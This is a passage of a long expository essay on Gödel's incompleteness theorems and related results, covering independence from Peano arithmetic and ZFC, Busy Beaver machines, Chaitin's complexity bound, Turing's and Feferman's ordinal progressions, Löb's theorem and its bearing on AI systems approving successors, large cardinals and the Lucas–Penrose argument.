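G means that F does not prove the result of filling the blank in formula number *q* with *q*. That result is G itself, so G is true exactly when F does not prove G.

If F proved G, the proof would have a code, and F could prove by calculation that this was the code of a proof of G. F would then prove that G has a proof, which amounts to proving not-G, and F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true.

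Written out, G is an extremely long statement about natural numbers, and F proves that G is true if and only if F does not prove G. People often describe G as a sentence that "says of itself" that it is unprovable, but Panu Raatikainen's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cautions against taking this description too literally. G resembles the liar paradox, "this sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. But G isn't paradoxical, because a statement can be true without F proving it.

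Gödel found the theorem through the liar paradox. In 1930 he was trying to help Hilbert's programme by proving that a stronger theory was consistent, and he needed to express "this statement of arithmetic is true" within arithmetic. He found that this was impossible, because it would allow the liar paradox to be constructed in arithmetic. Yet arithmetic can express "F proves this statement". So the true statements cannot be exactly those F proves, and if everything F proves is true, there are truths F cannot prove. Gödel avoided the notion of truth in his published proof because some of the philosophers around him in Vienna considered it suspect or even meaningless.

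So far the argument shows that F does not prove G. For G to be independent of F, F must also not refute G, and consistency alone doesn't guarantee this. A consistent system could prove "M stops" while also proving "M is still running after 1 step", "M is still running after 2 steps" and so on for every number. The system would never derive a contradiction from these, because a proof can use only finitely many of them. Gödel therefore made the stronger assumption that F is not like this, which he called ω-consistency.

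In 1936 the American logician J. Barkley Rosser removed this extra assumption with a more elaborate sentence, R, which means "for every proof of R in F, there is an earlier proof of not-R". One proof is earlier than another if it has a smaller code. Here is why a consistent F can neither prove nor refute R:

- Suppose F proves R. Since F is consistent, no proof of not-R comes earlier, and F can confirm this by checking the finitely many smaller codes. F would therefore prove that R has a proof with no earlier proof of not-R. That makes R false, so F would prove not-R and contradict itself.
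- Suppose F proves not-R. Since F is consistent, none of the codes up to that proof's code belongs to a proof of R, and F can check this too. Any proof of R would therefore come after the proof of not-R. That makes R true, so F would prove R and contradict itself.

### The second theorem

The second theorem comes from carrying out the argument about G inside F. The argument showed that if F is consistent, then G is true. It uses only elementary reasoning about numbers, so F can prove this implication, provided F has a little induction. If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G. But a consistent F does not prove G, so it cannot prove its own consistency.

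Hilbert had hoped to justify the powerful methods of modern mathematics by proving that they were consistent. The proof was to use only simple methods that nobody doubted. The second incompleteness theorem undermined this plan, because if a powerful system cannot prove its own consistency, a weaker part of it can't either.

The theorem doesn't make consistency doubtful, though. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency, so a system's proof of its own consistency would give us little reassurance. A different system may also be able to prove the first one consistent. For example, ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Gerhard Gentzen gave another proof in 1936, using induction along a certain infinite ordering as well as along the natural numbers.

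The theorem also depends on how the system expresses its consistency. Suppose, following Rosser, that we count something as a proof only if no earlier proof establishes the opposite. A consistent F can then easily prove that 0 = 1 has no "proof" in this sense, because F has a proof of 0 ≠ 1 and can verify that no smaller code belongs to a proof of 0 = 1. This shows only that any proof of 0 = 1 would come after the proof of 0 ≠ 1 and so would not count. It doesn't rule out such a proof.

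### Unprovable and unknowable

For every system that meets the conditions of the first theorem, there is a truth that the system does not prove. It doesn't follow that some truth is unprovable in every system, just as there is no largest number even though every number has a larger one. Raatikainen calls it a common misunderstanding that the theorem establishes truths that cannot be proved at all. The common description of Gödel's sentence as "true but unprovable" omits the system in which it is unprovable.

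Any truth is provable in some system, since we could add it as an axiom. This is pointless unless we have reason to believe the new axiom, but we often do. For example, the Gödel sentence for Peano arithmetic is true if Peano arithmetic is consistent, and ZFC proves both its consistency and the Gödel sentence.

The Gödel sentence for ZFC is harder to establish. It is true if ZFC is consistent, but in that case ZFC cannot prove its own consistency. Nearly all mathematics can be carried out in ZFC, yet anyone who accepts the sentence has to rely on something more, such as the absence of any known contradiction or a proof in a stronger set theory. Raatikainen notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that mathematicians today would not regard such a proof as "unproblematic and conclusive". The theorem still doesn't show that the sentence is unknowable.

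For premise 2, this means that a reasoner restricted to one consistent system will never prove some truths, even with unlimited time. Hilbert wanted every problem to be solvable in finitely many steps from finitely many hypotheses. Gödel's theorem leaves open whether each problem has suitable hypotheses, but it rules out a single list of hypotheses that is enough to solve every problem.

### Ordinary mathematics that Peano arithmetic cannot prove

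Statements much simpler than Gödel's artificial sentence can also be impossible to prove or refute within a system. Some polynomial equations, such as *x*² + *y*² = 3, have no whole-number solutions. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that mathematicians can translate any question about whether a program stops into a question about whether such an equation has whole-number solutions. So for any sound system with enough arithmetic, there is an equation that has no whole-number solutions, but the system cannot prove that it has none.

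Goodstein's theorem is an example that mathematicians cared about before they knew it was independent of Peano arithmetic. We write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way. Then we change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1. We write the result in powers of 3, change every 3 to a 4, subtract 1 again, and continue. Starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, we get 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. Changing this 3 to a 4 and subtracting 1 gives 3 again. There are now no 4s to change, so each step only subtracts 1, giving 2, 1 and 0.

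If the sequence starts from 4, which is 2², the next number is 3³ − 1 = 26, followed by 41, 60, 83 and 109. The sequence eventually reaches 0, but the number of steps has more than 121 million digits. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein proved that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number. His proof used infinite numbers, which ZFC can handle. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic cannot prove the theorem.

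Peano arithmetic can still prove every individual case by calculating the sequence until it reaches 0, but it has no single finite proof that covers every starting number. An unlimited reasoner that used only Peano arithmetic could confirm any number of cases without ever proving the general theorem.

The Paris–Harrington theorem, from 1977, is about patterns that must appear in large enough collections. For example, any six people include either three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. Ramsey's theorem generalises this to larger groups and more kinds of relationship, and Peano arithmetic proves its finite version. Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington applied this version to collections of numbers and required the group found to have at least as many members as its smallest number, so {3, 8, 10} qualifies but {5, 8, 10} does not. The stronger version is also true, but it implies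 that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so by the second theorem Peano arithmetic cannot prove it.

Both results are established mathematics. A reasoner that switched from Peano arithmetic to ZFC would find proofs of both by listing everything ZFC can prove, so their independence from Peano arithmetic shows a weakness of that system rather than a limit on knowledge.

### The continuum hypothesis

The continuum hypothesis is a more serious case, because it is independent of ZFC itself. Cantor had shown that there are more real numbers than natural numbers, although both collections are infinite. The hypothesis is that no collection has a size in between. Gödel showed in the late 1930s that ZFC cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC cannot prove it either, provided ZFC is consistent. Each did this by showing how to construct a version of the world of sets that satisfies all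 the axioms, rather than by using the incompleteness theorems. The hypothesis is true in Gödel's version and false in Cohen's.

Proving that a statement is independent of ZFC sometimes shows whether it is true. If Goldbach's conjecture were false, some even number would be a counterexample, and checking that number would refute the conjecture in ZFC. So a proof that ZFC cannot refute the conjecture would also prove it true. The same applies to every Π₁ sentence, including Gödel's. But no finite check could reveal a counterexample to the continuum hypothesis, so its independence does not indicate whether it is true. Raatikainen adds that it may have no truth value.

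Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If such a statement has no truth value, it doesn't prevent a reasoner from knowing every truth. If it is true or false, a reasoner that only derives theorems from ZFC will never find out which, however fast it works.

### A small machine that ZFC cannot settle

Every program either halts or runs for ever, but for some quite small programs ZFC cannot prove which. The simplest kind of example is a Turing machine that lists every proof in ZFC and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, this machine runs for ever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does, because it would then prove its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out.

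Building such a machine with few states takes skill. *A relatively small turing machine whose behavior is independent of set theory* (Yedidia, 2015) describes one with 340,943 states. The list below, from BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, gives the lower records set since then.

| States | Date | Who found the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| 1,919 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
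| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

The 7,910-state machine searches for a counterexample to a statement about graphs, and it relies on a result by Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. The later record-holders search directly for a contradiction. The last three come with computer-checked proofs, which people wrote in Rocq (formerly Coq) with help from AI models. The machines leave out the axiom of choice, the C in ZFC, but including it would not change which programs set theory can prove never stop.

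These machines also limit which Busy Beaver numbers ZFC can determine. If ZFC proved the exact value of BB(215), it could prove that the 215-state machine never halts, by checking that it runs for more than that many steps. This would prove ZFC's consistency, so if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove the value of BB(215). It can prove the value of BB(5), so the first value it cannot prove is one of BB(6) through BB(215).

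The true threshold is probably much nearer the lower end. A commenter on Aaronson's *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on* called the 745-state record "comically high", and it has since fallen by more than two-thirds. Aaronson has conjectured that the threshold is at most 20 for set theory and at most 10 for Peano arithmetic. Joshua Zelinsky, commenting on Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, argued that the very long running times of some small machines make it more plausible that ZFC cannot settle whether some small machine halts. This argument is only suggestive, because any machine that halts can be proved to halt, however long it runs.

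### Chaitin's version

In the early 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin found another proof of incompleteness, which seems to measure how much a system can prove. It uses the Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols, which is the length of the shortest program in a fixed programming language that prints the string and then stops.

In a suitable language, the program `print "01" 500000 times` prints the million-digit string 010101…. The program has 23 characters, or 184 bits at 8 bits per character, so the string's complexity is at most 184 bits. A million coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, will almost certainly have no such pattern, and the shortest program that prints them must contain nearly the whole string.

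A counting argument shows that strings of high complexity are extremely common. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits, but fewer than 2^999,990 programs shorter than 999,990 bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one in a thousand of the strings can have a complexity below 999,990. Yet Chaitin showed that a formal system can hardly ever prove that a particular string has high complexity.

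Suppose F is consistent and has enough arithmetic. Let B be a program that lists F's proofs until it finds a proof of "the complexity of *s* is greater than *L*" for some string *s*, then prints *s* and stops. B contains F's axioms and rules, instructions for the search, and the number *L*. If everything except *L* takes 10,000 bits and *L* is 10,014, which takes 14 bits in binary, then B is 10,014 bits long.

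If F proved that a specific string had a complexity greater than 10,014, B would find the first such proof and print the string in it. But B is only 10,014 bits long, so that string's complexity would be at most 10,014. F could also prove this from B's steps, so F would be inconsistent. F therefore cannot prove that any specific string has a complexity above 10,014, although all but finitely many strings do.

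The proof is like a puzzle about "the smallest number that nobody can describe in fewer than thirteen words". This phrase has twelve words, so it appears to describe a number that nobody can describe so briefly. B similarly uses a short description to pick out a string that supposedly has no short description.

More computing power does not help, because B's length does not depend on how long it runs. The reasoner could run all programs of up to 10,014 bits in parallel and note which strings they print. Each time a program printed a string, the reasoner would learn an upper limit on that string's complexity. But some shorter programs would still be running, and the reasoner could not in general tell whether one of them would eventually print the same string.

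### More axioms or more computation

Chaitin argued that a set of axioms contains a limited amount of information and that nobody can derive theorems containing more. In his analogy, a twenty-pound theorem cannot be derived from ten pounds of axioms. On this view, a reasoner that has reached the limits of its axioms needs new ones to go further, however much computing power it has.

For statements about complexity, this is nearly right. In the example, proving that some string has a complexity above a million bits would require a system that takes nearly a million bits to describe. If ZFC is consistent, Peano arithmetic could prove that consistency with one extra axiom giving the true value of the Busy Beaver number BB(215), but no amount of computation from its present axioms would yield that proof.

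However, the comparison with weight is misleading as a general account of mathematical knowledge. Robinson arithmetic, with its seven short axioms, proves *s* = *s* for every number *s*, including numbers with a billion random digits. The theorems about those numbers are not very interesting, but they have far higher Kolmogorov complexity than the axioms.

Chaitin's bound doesn't measure a theory's strength. Suppose we add the word "red" to Peano arithmetic, toss a coin to decide whether each of the first billion numbers is red, and add each result as an axiom. The new system takes about a billion more bits to describe, but it proves nothing new about addition or multiplication. ZFC has a far shorter description and proves much more about numbers. In 1998, Raatikainen argued more generally that the bound for a system depends on how we choose to encode programs, so it does not reflect the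 system's power. Some new knowledge requires new axioms, but their length is a poor guide to how much they will contribute.

### What the theorems mean for science and mathematics

Some writers have read the theorems as evidence that humans can never be omniscient. In *Undecidability and unpredictability*, the physicist Müller (2020) quotes a book by Driessen and Suarez that takes recent theorems to show that "man never will reach complete mathematical knowledge". Driessen and Suarez also hoped to make room for belief in an omniscient being. Müller rejects this pessimism and argues that such theorems are achievements of science.

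Müller's main example is Euclid's parallel postulate, which in a modern form allows exactly one parallel to a given line through any point not on it. For about two thousand years, people tried to prove it from Euclid's other assumptions. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians discovered consistent geometries that satisfy those assumptions but not the postulate. Müller concludes that the old question had no answer, because the other assumptions hold in different geometries, and the postulate holds in only some of them. Discovering this was a gain in knowledge. Hilbert would have agreed, since he counted a proof of impossibility as settling a problem.

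Müller extends this to the natural numbers. He suggests that we think of them as a structure described by our axioms, which leave some questions open just as Euclid's other assumptions do. We tend to think of the numbers instead as a definite collection about which every statement is either true or false, so that our axioms miss some of the facts. On Müller's view, "we can know what there is to know", since the questions that our axioms leave open have no answers. This would rescue part of premise 2 by reducing the number of truths that a reasoner has to find.

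But this is hard to accept for programs. Suppose a program M searches for a proof that it never stops. If F is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the axiom "M stops". Anything that satisfies the new axioms must include extra "numbers" that come after all of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and M's supposed stopping time is one of these. Anyone who runs M will still never see it stop, so the question has an answer, and the system with the extra axiom gives the wrong one. Müller's account fits geometry well, and perhaps the continuum hypothesis, but a reasoner cannot choose the answer to whether a program stops.

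Natalie Wolchover, who gathered views on the theorems for Quanta Magazine in May 2026 in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, suggests that when one new axiom would prove a statement and another would refute it, truth starts to depend on our preferences or assumptions. By the same distinction, this worry is reasonable for the continuum hypothesis but not for whether M stops.

The physicist Claus Kiefer told her that the continuum hypothesis might make a final theory of physics incomplete, and that space and time should therefore consist of separate points. His example is the undecidable question of whether certain systems of atoms have an energy gap. But the 2015 proof by Toby Cubitt and his colleagues encodes Turing machines in an infinite grid of atoms. The undecidability comes from the halting problem, and it arises even though the grid already consists of separate points.

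The logicians and philosophers disagree mostly about emphasis. Raatikainen thinks current methods cannot solve some problems even in principle, and that progress may require new concepts. He expects mathematical knowledge to range from facts beyond doubt to increasingly uncertain hypotheses. Rebecca Goldstein emphasises that formal systems leave out some of what we know about numbers through intuition. Jouko Väänänen describes a trade-off between how much a logic can express and how effectively we can prove things in it. For example, the logic of "and", "or" and "not" is easy to decide because we can check every combination of true and false, but it can express very little.

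Rachael Alvir, a logician at the University of Waterloo, disputes the usual story that Gödel ended Hilbert's hopes. She points out that Gödel expressly denied in his 1931 paper that his results contradicted Hilbert's formalist standpoint, and that he described the undecidable statements in a footnote as undecidable only relative to a particular system. Gödel often discussed an endless sequence of increasingly strong systems in which every well-formulated question might eventually have an answer. Alvir thinks the theorems alone cannot settle whether any mathematical question is undecidable in every acceptable system.

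## Whether a reasoner can escape by adding axioms

Gödel's theorems limit each formal system separately, and a reasoner doesn't have to keep to one system. Anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic has reason to believe that it is consistent, although Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. So the reasoner can add "Peano arithmetic is consistent" as a new axiom. The larger system proves the old system's Gödel sentence but cannot prove its own consistency, so the reasoner adds that as well, and continues:

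| Stage | Axioms |
|---|---|
| 0 | Peano arithmetic |
| 1 | Stage 0, plus "stage 0 is consistent" |
| 2 | Stage 1, plus "stage 1 is consistent" |
| ω | Everything in stages 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on |
| ω + 1 | Stage ω, plus "stage ω is consistent" |

Stage ω (omega) is the first stage after all the finite ones. It has infinitely many axioms, but a short program can list them, so it is an ordinary formal system. A proof in it uses only finitely many axioms, so if every finite stage is consistent, stage ω is too. It then cannot prove its own consistency, by the second theorem, so the reasoner moves on to stage ω + 1. The stages continue through ω + 2, ω + 3 and so on to ω × 2, and much later reach ω × ω and ω^ω. These labels are called ordinals, and they extend counting beyond the finite numbers.

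To write "stage ω is consistent" as a sentence of arithmetic, the reasoner has to give a program that lists the stage's infinitely many axioms. Each stage therefore needs a notation, which either names the previous stage or, for a stage such as ω, contains a program that lists an endless rising sequence of earlier stages. Many programs list the same sequence, and Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, points out that the choice of program affects what the reasoner can prove from stage ω + 1 onwards.

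### Turing's theorem and its catch

Turing studied this process in his 1939 paper *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*. He proved that for every true Π₁ sentence, there is a notation for stage ω + 1 that makes the sentence provable. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the reasoner could therefore prove it by adding only consistency axioms. Turing wrote that the theorem "as usual is of no value", although it seems to rescue premise 2 for a very large class of questions.

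The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* includes a simpler trick that shows why. Let L be the list of axioms that a program produces by following two instructions:

1. List every axiom of Peano arithmetic.
2. Meanwhile, check the even numbers one by one. If one of them is a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, add 0 = 1 to the list.

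L contains exactly the axioms of Peano arithmetic if the conjecture is true, and is inconsistent if the conjecture is false. Peano arithmetic can prove that if L is consistent, then the conjecture is true. So a reasoner that adds "L is consistent" as an axiom can prove the conjecture immediately. But it has no good reason to add this axiom unless it already knows that the program will never add 0 = 1 to L, which means knowing the conjecture is true.

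Turing put a similar trick into the notation for stage ω, which combines all the stages that a program lists. The program lists stages 0, 1, 2 and so on while it checks even numbers. If it finds a counterexample, it lists stage ω + 1 instead. Stage ω would then include an axiom stating its own consistency, so by the second theorem it would be inconsistent. Therefore, if stage ω is consistent, there is no counterexample. Stage ω + 1 has an axiom stating that stage ω is consistent, so it can prove that there is no counterexample. The proof does not use the consistency axioms from the finite stages.

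A notation that refers to itself in this way is bad, because it describes a stage that comes after itself. The resulting system is inconsistent and proves everything. A reasoner that tried every possible notation would therefore "prove" both Goldbach's conjecture and its negation. It has to reject the bad notations, but no program can always identify them. If we replace Goldbach's conjecture in Turing's construction with "program P never stops", the notation is bad exactly when P stops, so a program that could tell good notations from bad ones would solve the halting problem.

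### From Π₁ sentences to all of arithmetic

Turing also hoped to prove statements that something happens infinitely often, such as the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Consistency axioms are too weak for this. For example, Goodstein's theorem says that for every starting number there is a step at which the Goodstein sequence reaches 0. Peano arithmetic cannot prove it even with every true Π₁ sentence added as an axiom, and these sentences include all correct consistency axioms.

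Turing considered a stronger kind of axiom called local reflection, which has the form "if F proves A, then A" for each statement A. The American logician Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that this is not enough either. If F already proves A, the axiom adds nothing. If F does not prove A, the axiom follows from the true Π₁ sentence "F does not prove A". So local reflection adds nothing beyond what the true Π₁ sentences imply.

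Feferman then used uniform reflection, which covers all numbers at once: "for every number *n*, if F proves that *n* has a given property, then *n* has it". Peano arithmetic can prove that it has a proof of Goodstein's theorem for each starting number, so one step of uniform reflection gives the general theorem. Feferman showed that repeating such steps along suitable notations makes every true statement of arithmetic provable at some stage.

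Feferman's proof needed stages up to ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, found the exact stages needed for different kinds of statement, all of which come before ω^ω. They call the existence of such a limit essentially a negative result. Turing had wondered whether the stage at which a theorem becomes provable might measure its depth. But if every truth can be proved by a fixed stage, however hard it is, the stage reveals little about its difficulty. Reaching the proof depends mostly on choosing a suitable notation for the stage, and recognising a suitable notation is at least as hard as recognising that the statement is true.

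The process does give real knowledge when the reasoner uses notations it can see are good, and the stages then measure strength. One example uses the ordinal ε₀, the first after all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Walsh describes how the logician Lev Beklemishev started from a weak form of arithmetic and added consistency axioms along a natural notation for ε₀. This produces exactly the Π₁ sentences that Peano arithmetic proves. To match Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the process has to continue to ε₀ × 2.

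But if the reasoner chooses its notations by a fixed rule, a program can list everything the reasoner will ever prove. Those theorems all belong to a single formal system, and Gödel's theorem applies to that system too. So adding axioms automatically doesn't escape the theorem, even if the process continues past every finite stage.

Turing described mathematical reasoning as a combination of intuition and ingenuity. Intuition means making spontaneous judgments, and ingenuity means arranging the steps of an argument so that each judgment is easy to accept. In his system, a machine can list all the proofs, so "ingenuity is replaced by patience", but judging that a notation is good still requires intuition. Unlimited computing power would supply the patience, but it would not make these judgments correct.

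### Löb's theorem

The reasoner cannot avoid adding axioms in stages by proving once and for all that whatever it proves is true. The German logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that no consistent system covered by the second incompleteness theorem can prove this about itself. His theorem says that if F proves "if F proves A, then A", then F already proves A. If F could prove "if F proves A, then A" for every statement A, it could do so for 0 = 1. It would then prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent.

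Löb's theorem follows from the second incompleteness theorem:

1. Suppose F proves "if F proves A, then A".
2. Add not-A to F as an axiom, and call the new system F*. Since F* proves not-A, it also proves that F does not prove A.
3. If F does not prove A, then adding not-A to F causes no contradiction. F* can carry out this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By the second theorem, F* is inconsistent. Since adding not-A to F leads to a contradiction, F proves A.

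The reasoner can still add "whatever F proves is true" as an axiom, which is roughly what Feferman did. But the new system can prove things that F could not, and the axiom does not cover those proofs. If the axiom also covered proofs that use it, the system would be inconsistent.

The same problem affects formal theories of knowledge and belief, which often include the axiom "if the agent knows A, then A is true". In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) shows that the most popular of these theories have this problem when agents can reason about self-referential sentences, and proposes two sets of axioms that avoid it.

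The reasoner can still conclude A whenever it finds a proof of A in F. It only lacks a proof, in advance, that everything it will ever prove is true.

### Approving a successor

An AI that builds other AIs may need such an advance guarantee. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which can then do the same. Suppose a machine controls a dam and opens a gate only after proving in F that the town below will not flood. It is considering a replacement that has faster hardware but the same axioms and the same rule.

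The old machine can prove that the new one won't open a gate unless F proves that doing so is safe. To approve the replacement, it must also prove that whenever F proves this, opening the gate really is safe. Löb's theorem prevents it from proving this, even though it relies on F for its own decisions. The old machine could approve a machine that used a weaker system, if F could prove the weaker system sound. But that machine would need a still weaker successor, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

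Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered a partial solution. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), they constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's system falls below a chosen strength. The same paper suggests that the new machine could only find proofs. The old machine would check each proof before opening a gate, so it would never need to trust the new machine's future proofs in general. This is safe, but it gives up much of the benefit of a successor that can act alone.

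Other proposals do not require complete proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve similar successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results of that kind. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, and concludes that the formal obstacles limit self-improving AI systems but do not make them impossible. Engineers already replace machines without proving that every future decision will be correct, so Löb's theorem is mainly a problem for designers who want that level of certainty.

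### What could justify a new axiom

Consistency axioms settle only some questions. Gödel's and Cohen's methods can produce two universes of sets that have the same natural numbers, with the continuum hypothesis true in one and false in the other. So even if a reasoner added every truth of arithmetic to ZFC, the hypothesis would remain undecided, and the reasoner would need a new axiom about sets to settle it.

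In a 1947 article on the continuum problem, Gödel described two ways to justify such an axiom. It might follow from a better understanding of what a set is, or mathematicians might accept it for its consequences, as physicists accept a successful theory. For the second, he had in mind axioms that make many results easier to prove, including results people can check without the axiom, and provide powerful methods for solving other problems.

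The main candidates are large cardinal axioms, which say that certain enormous infinite sets exist. One of the weakest says there is an "inaccessible" size, larger than the set of natural numbers, that nobody can reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. If such a size exists, the sets built before reaching it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC, so ZFC is consistent. Supporters compare the step to an inaccessible size with the step from finite numbers to the first infinite size, which nobody can reach by combining finitely many finite sets.

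A result about infinite games illustrates Gödel's appeal to consequences. Two players take turns choosing the digits of an infinite decimal, and the first player wins if the number belongs to a set agreed on beforehand. In 1970 Donald Martin used a large cardinal axiom to prove that, for a broad class of sets, one of the players has a winning strategy. In 1975 he proved this for the Borel sets, an important part of that class, using only ZFC. A consequence of the axiom was thus proved without it, much as an experiment can confirm a prediction.

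Large cardinal axioms also settle questions that ZFC leaves open. For example, ZFC cannot determine whether every set of real numbers in a certain family has a well-defined length. These sets are built from simple ones by repeatedly projecting from higher dimensions and taking everything outside the result. In the 1980s, mathematicians showed that stronger large cardinal axioms imply that all these sets have a length.

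Walsh describes another argument for these axioms, based on how well they agree with one another. Set theorists have extended ZFC in many ways, for different reasons, and some of the extensions contradict each other. But set theorists can rank the extensions they actually work with by strength, and the stronger ones prove everything about natural numbers that the weaker ones do. The set theorist John Steel wrote, "There is no divergence at the arithmetic level". The philosopher Penelope Maddy has proposed choosing axioms that make set theory as strong as possible in roughly this sense.

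A reasoner could not follow Maddy's rule mechanically. For some artificial statements, adding either the statement or its negation makes ZFC stronger, but adding both would make it inconsistent. The rule works only for "natural" theories, and Walsh points out that nobody has defined these precisely. The pattern might even be an illusion caused by too few examples.

Jutla and Sharma are more sceptical about set theory's usefulness. They argue that the theory of large cardinals has produced almost no tools that scientists, engineers or even most pure mathematicians use. This is a fair complaint if axioms are meant to be useful outside set theory. It is a weaker objection to their truth, since a true statement about very large sets may have no use in engineering.

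New axioms can also be inconsistent. In the late 1960s William Reinhardt proposed an especially strong large cardinal axiom, and in 1971 Kenneth Kunen proved that it contradicts ZFC. An unlimited reasoner would eventually find any such contradiction, but it could never confirm by searching that there was none.

If ZFC with a large cardinal axiom is consistent, every Π₁ sentence it proves is true, even if the axiom is false, because ZFC could refute a false Π₁ sentence by checking a counterexample. So a reasoner that doubts whether large cardinals exist could still use the axiom to prove that some programs never stop, provided it had good reason to think that the axiom and ZFC are consistent together.

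### Whether the continuum hypothesis has an answer

Gödel hoped that large cardinal axioms would settle the continuum hypothesis. In 1967 Azriel Lévy and Robert Solovay showed that the usual ones do not, since Cohen's method can make the hypothesis true or false without removing the large cardinals.

The set theorist Hugh Woodin thinks the continuum hypothesis has an answer, though he has changed his mind about what it is. Around 2000 he argued that the hypothesis is false, using an axiom called (\*) that puts exactly one size of infinity between those of the natural numbers and the real numbers. In 2021 David Asperó and Ralf Schindler proved that this axiom follows from a strong form of Martin's Maximum, a principle that set theorists had developed separately. This connection is the sort of evidence Gödel wanted. By then, however, Woodin was working on a different axiom, "V = Ultimate L",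 which would make the hypothesis true. The case for that axiom depends partly on one of his conjectures about large cardinals.

Joel David Hamkins (2012) argues in *The Set-Theoretic Multiverse* that many universes of sets are real, not just one. The continuum hypothesis is true in some and false in others, and mathematicians already know a great deal about how to move between them. On his view, this knowledge is the answer to the continuum problem. He also argues that no new axiom could settle the question by being obviously true, because mathematicians have so much experience of both kinds of universe that they would doubt any axiom that excluded one.

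His example is Chris Freiling's 1986 argument against the continuum hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, we can order the real numbers so that each has only countably many before it, meaning no more than there are natural numbers. Suppose two darts are thrown at random at a line. Once the first dart has landed, the second has no chance of hitting one of the countably many numbers before it. By symmetry, the first has no chance of hitting a number before the second. But unless the darts land on the same point, which also has no chance of happening, one of the two numbers must come before the other. Freiling concluded that the hypothesis is false.

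The argument did not persuade most mathematicians. It assumes that "the second number comes before the first" has a definite probability, which is false if the hypothesis is true. Hamkins takes their reaction as support for his view, because they rejected a plausible principle once they saw that it would exclude universes they knew well. Someone who believes in a single universe could reply that mathematicians rejected the principle because the argument from probability was weak, and that a better argument might still persuade them.

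If Hamkins is right about the continuum hypothesis, a reasoner that knows how the hypothesis behaves in the different universes lacks no knowledge when it cannot say whether the hypothesis is true. If Woodin is right that there is a single answer, the reasoner has to find and justify a new axiom, which it cannot do just by deriving more theorems from ZFC.

Hamkins also suggests that even the natural numbers may differ between universes, so that some questions of arithmetic have no single answer. Like Müller's similar claim, this is much harder to accept, because whether a program stops does not depend on which universe we choose.

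## Whether human mathematicians know what no machine can

Turing left it to intuition to judge notations, because no program can always judge them correctly. If human intuition could, people would be able to know mathematical truths that a superintelligent computer would never reach, even with unlimited time and memory, and Premise 2 would fail. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that human minds surpass machines in this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that if Lucas is right, nobody can build a machine with all the cognitive abilities of a human being, even in principle.

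### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Suppose someone claims that a particular machine M is a complete model of a human mind.
2. M applies definite rules to definite starting assumptions, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of a formal system F.
3. M can do simple arithmetic, since people can, and it is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, F has a Gödel sentence G that M cannot produce as true.
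4. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that G is true.
5. The person can therefore do something that M cannot, so M is not a complete model of the mind.

Lucas claimed only that minds are different from machines, not better, and he accepted that machines might outdo people at nearly everything. Turing had already objected that outwitting one machine is a "petty triumph", because another machine could answer the question that defeated the first. Lucas replied that a model of the mind has to be one definite machine. He compared the dispute to a game in which a mechanist proposes a machine and Lucas finds a sentence it cannot produce. If the mechanist adds that sentence to the machine, the result is a new machine with a new Gödel sentence.

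The mechanist could instead build a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences automatically. But as with the repeated addition of consistency axioms, a program can list everything this machine proves, so it has a Gödel sentence too. Douglas Hofstadter objected that no program can name all the ordinals needed to continue the process, and that people might run out of names as well. In his 2003 retrospect, *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas answered that he needs only the next ordinal after the mechanist's latest one, which is an easy step. But he also needs to know that the latest machine is consistent. If the mechanist used a bad notation, the machine is inconsistent and its Gödel sentence is false. So Lucas also has to recognise good notations, which is harder than finding the next ordinal.

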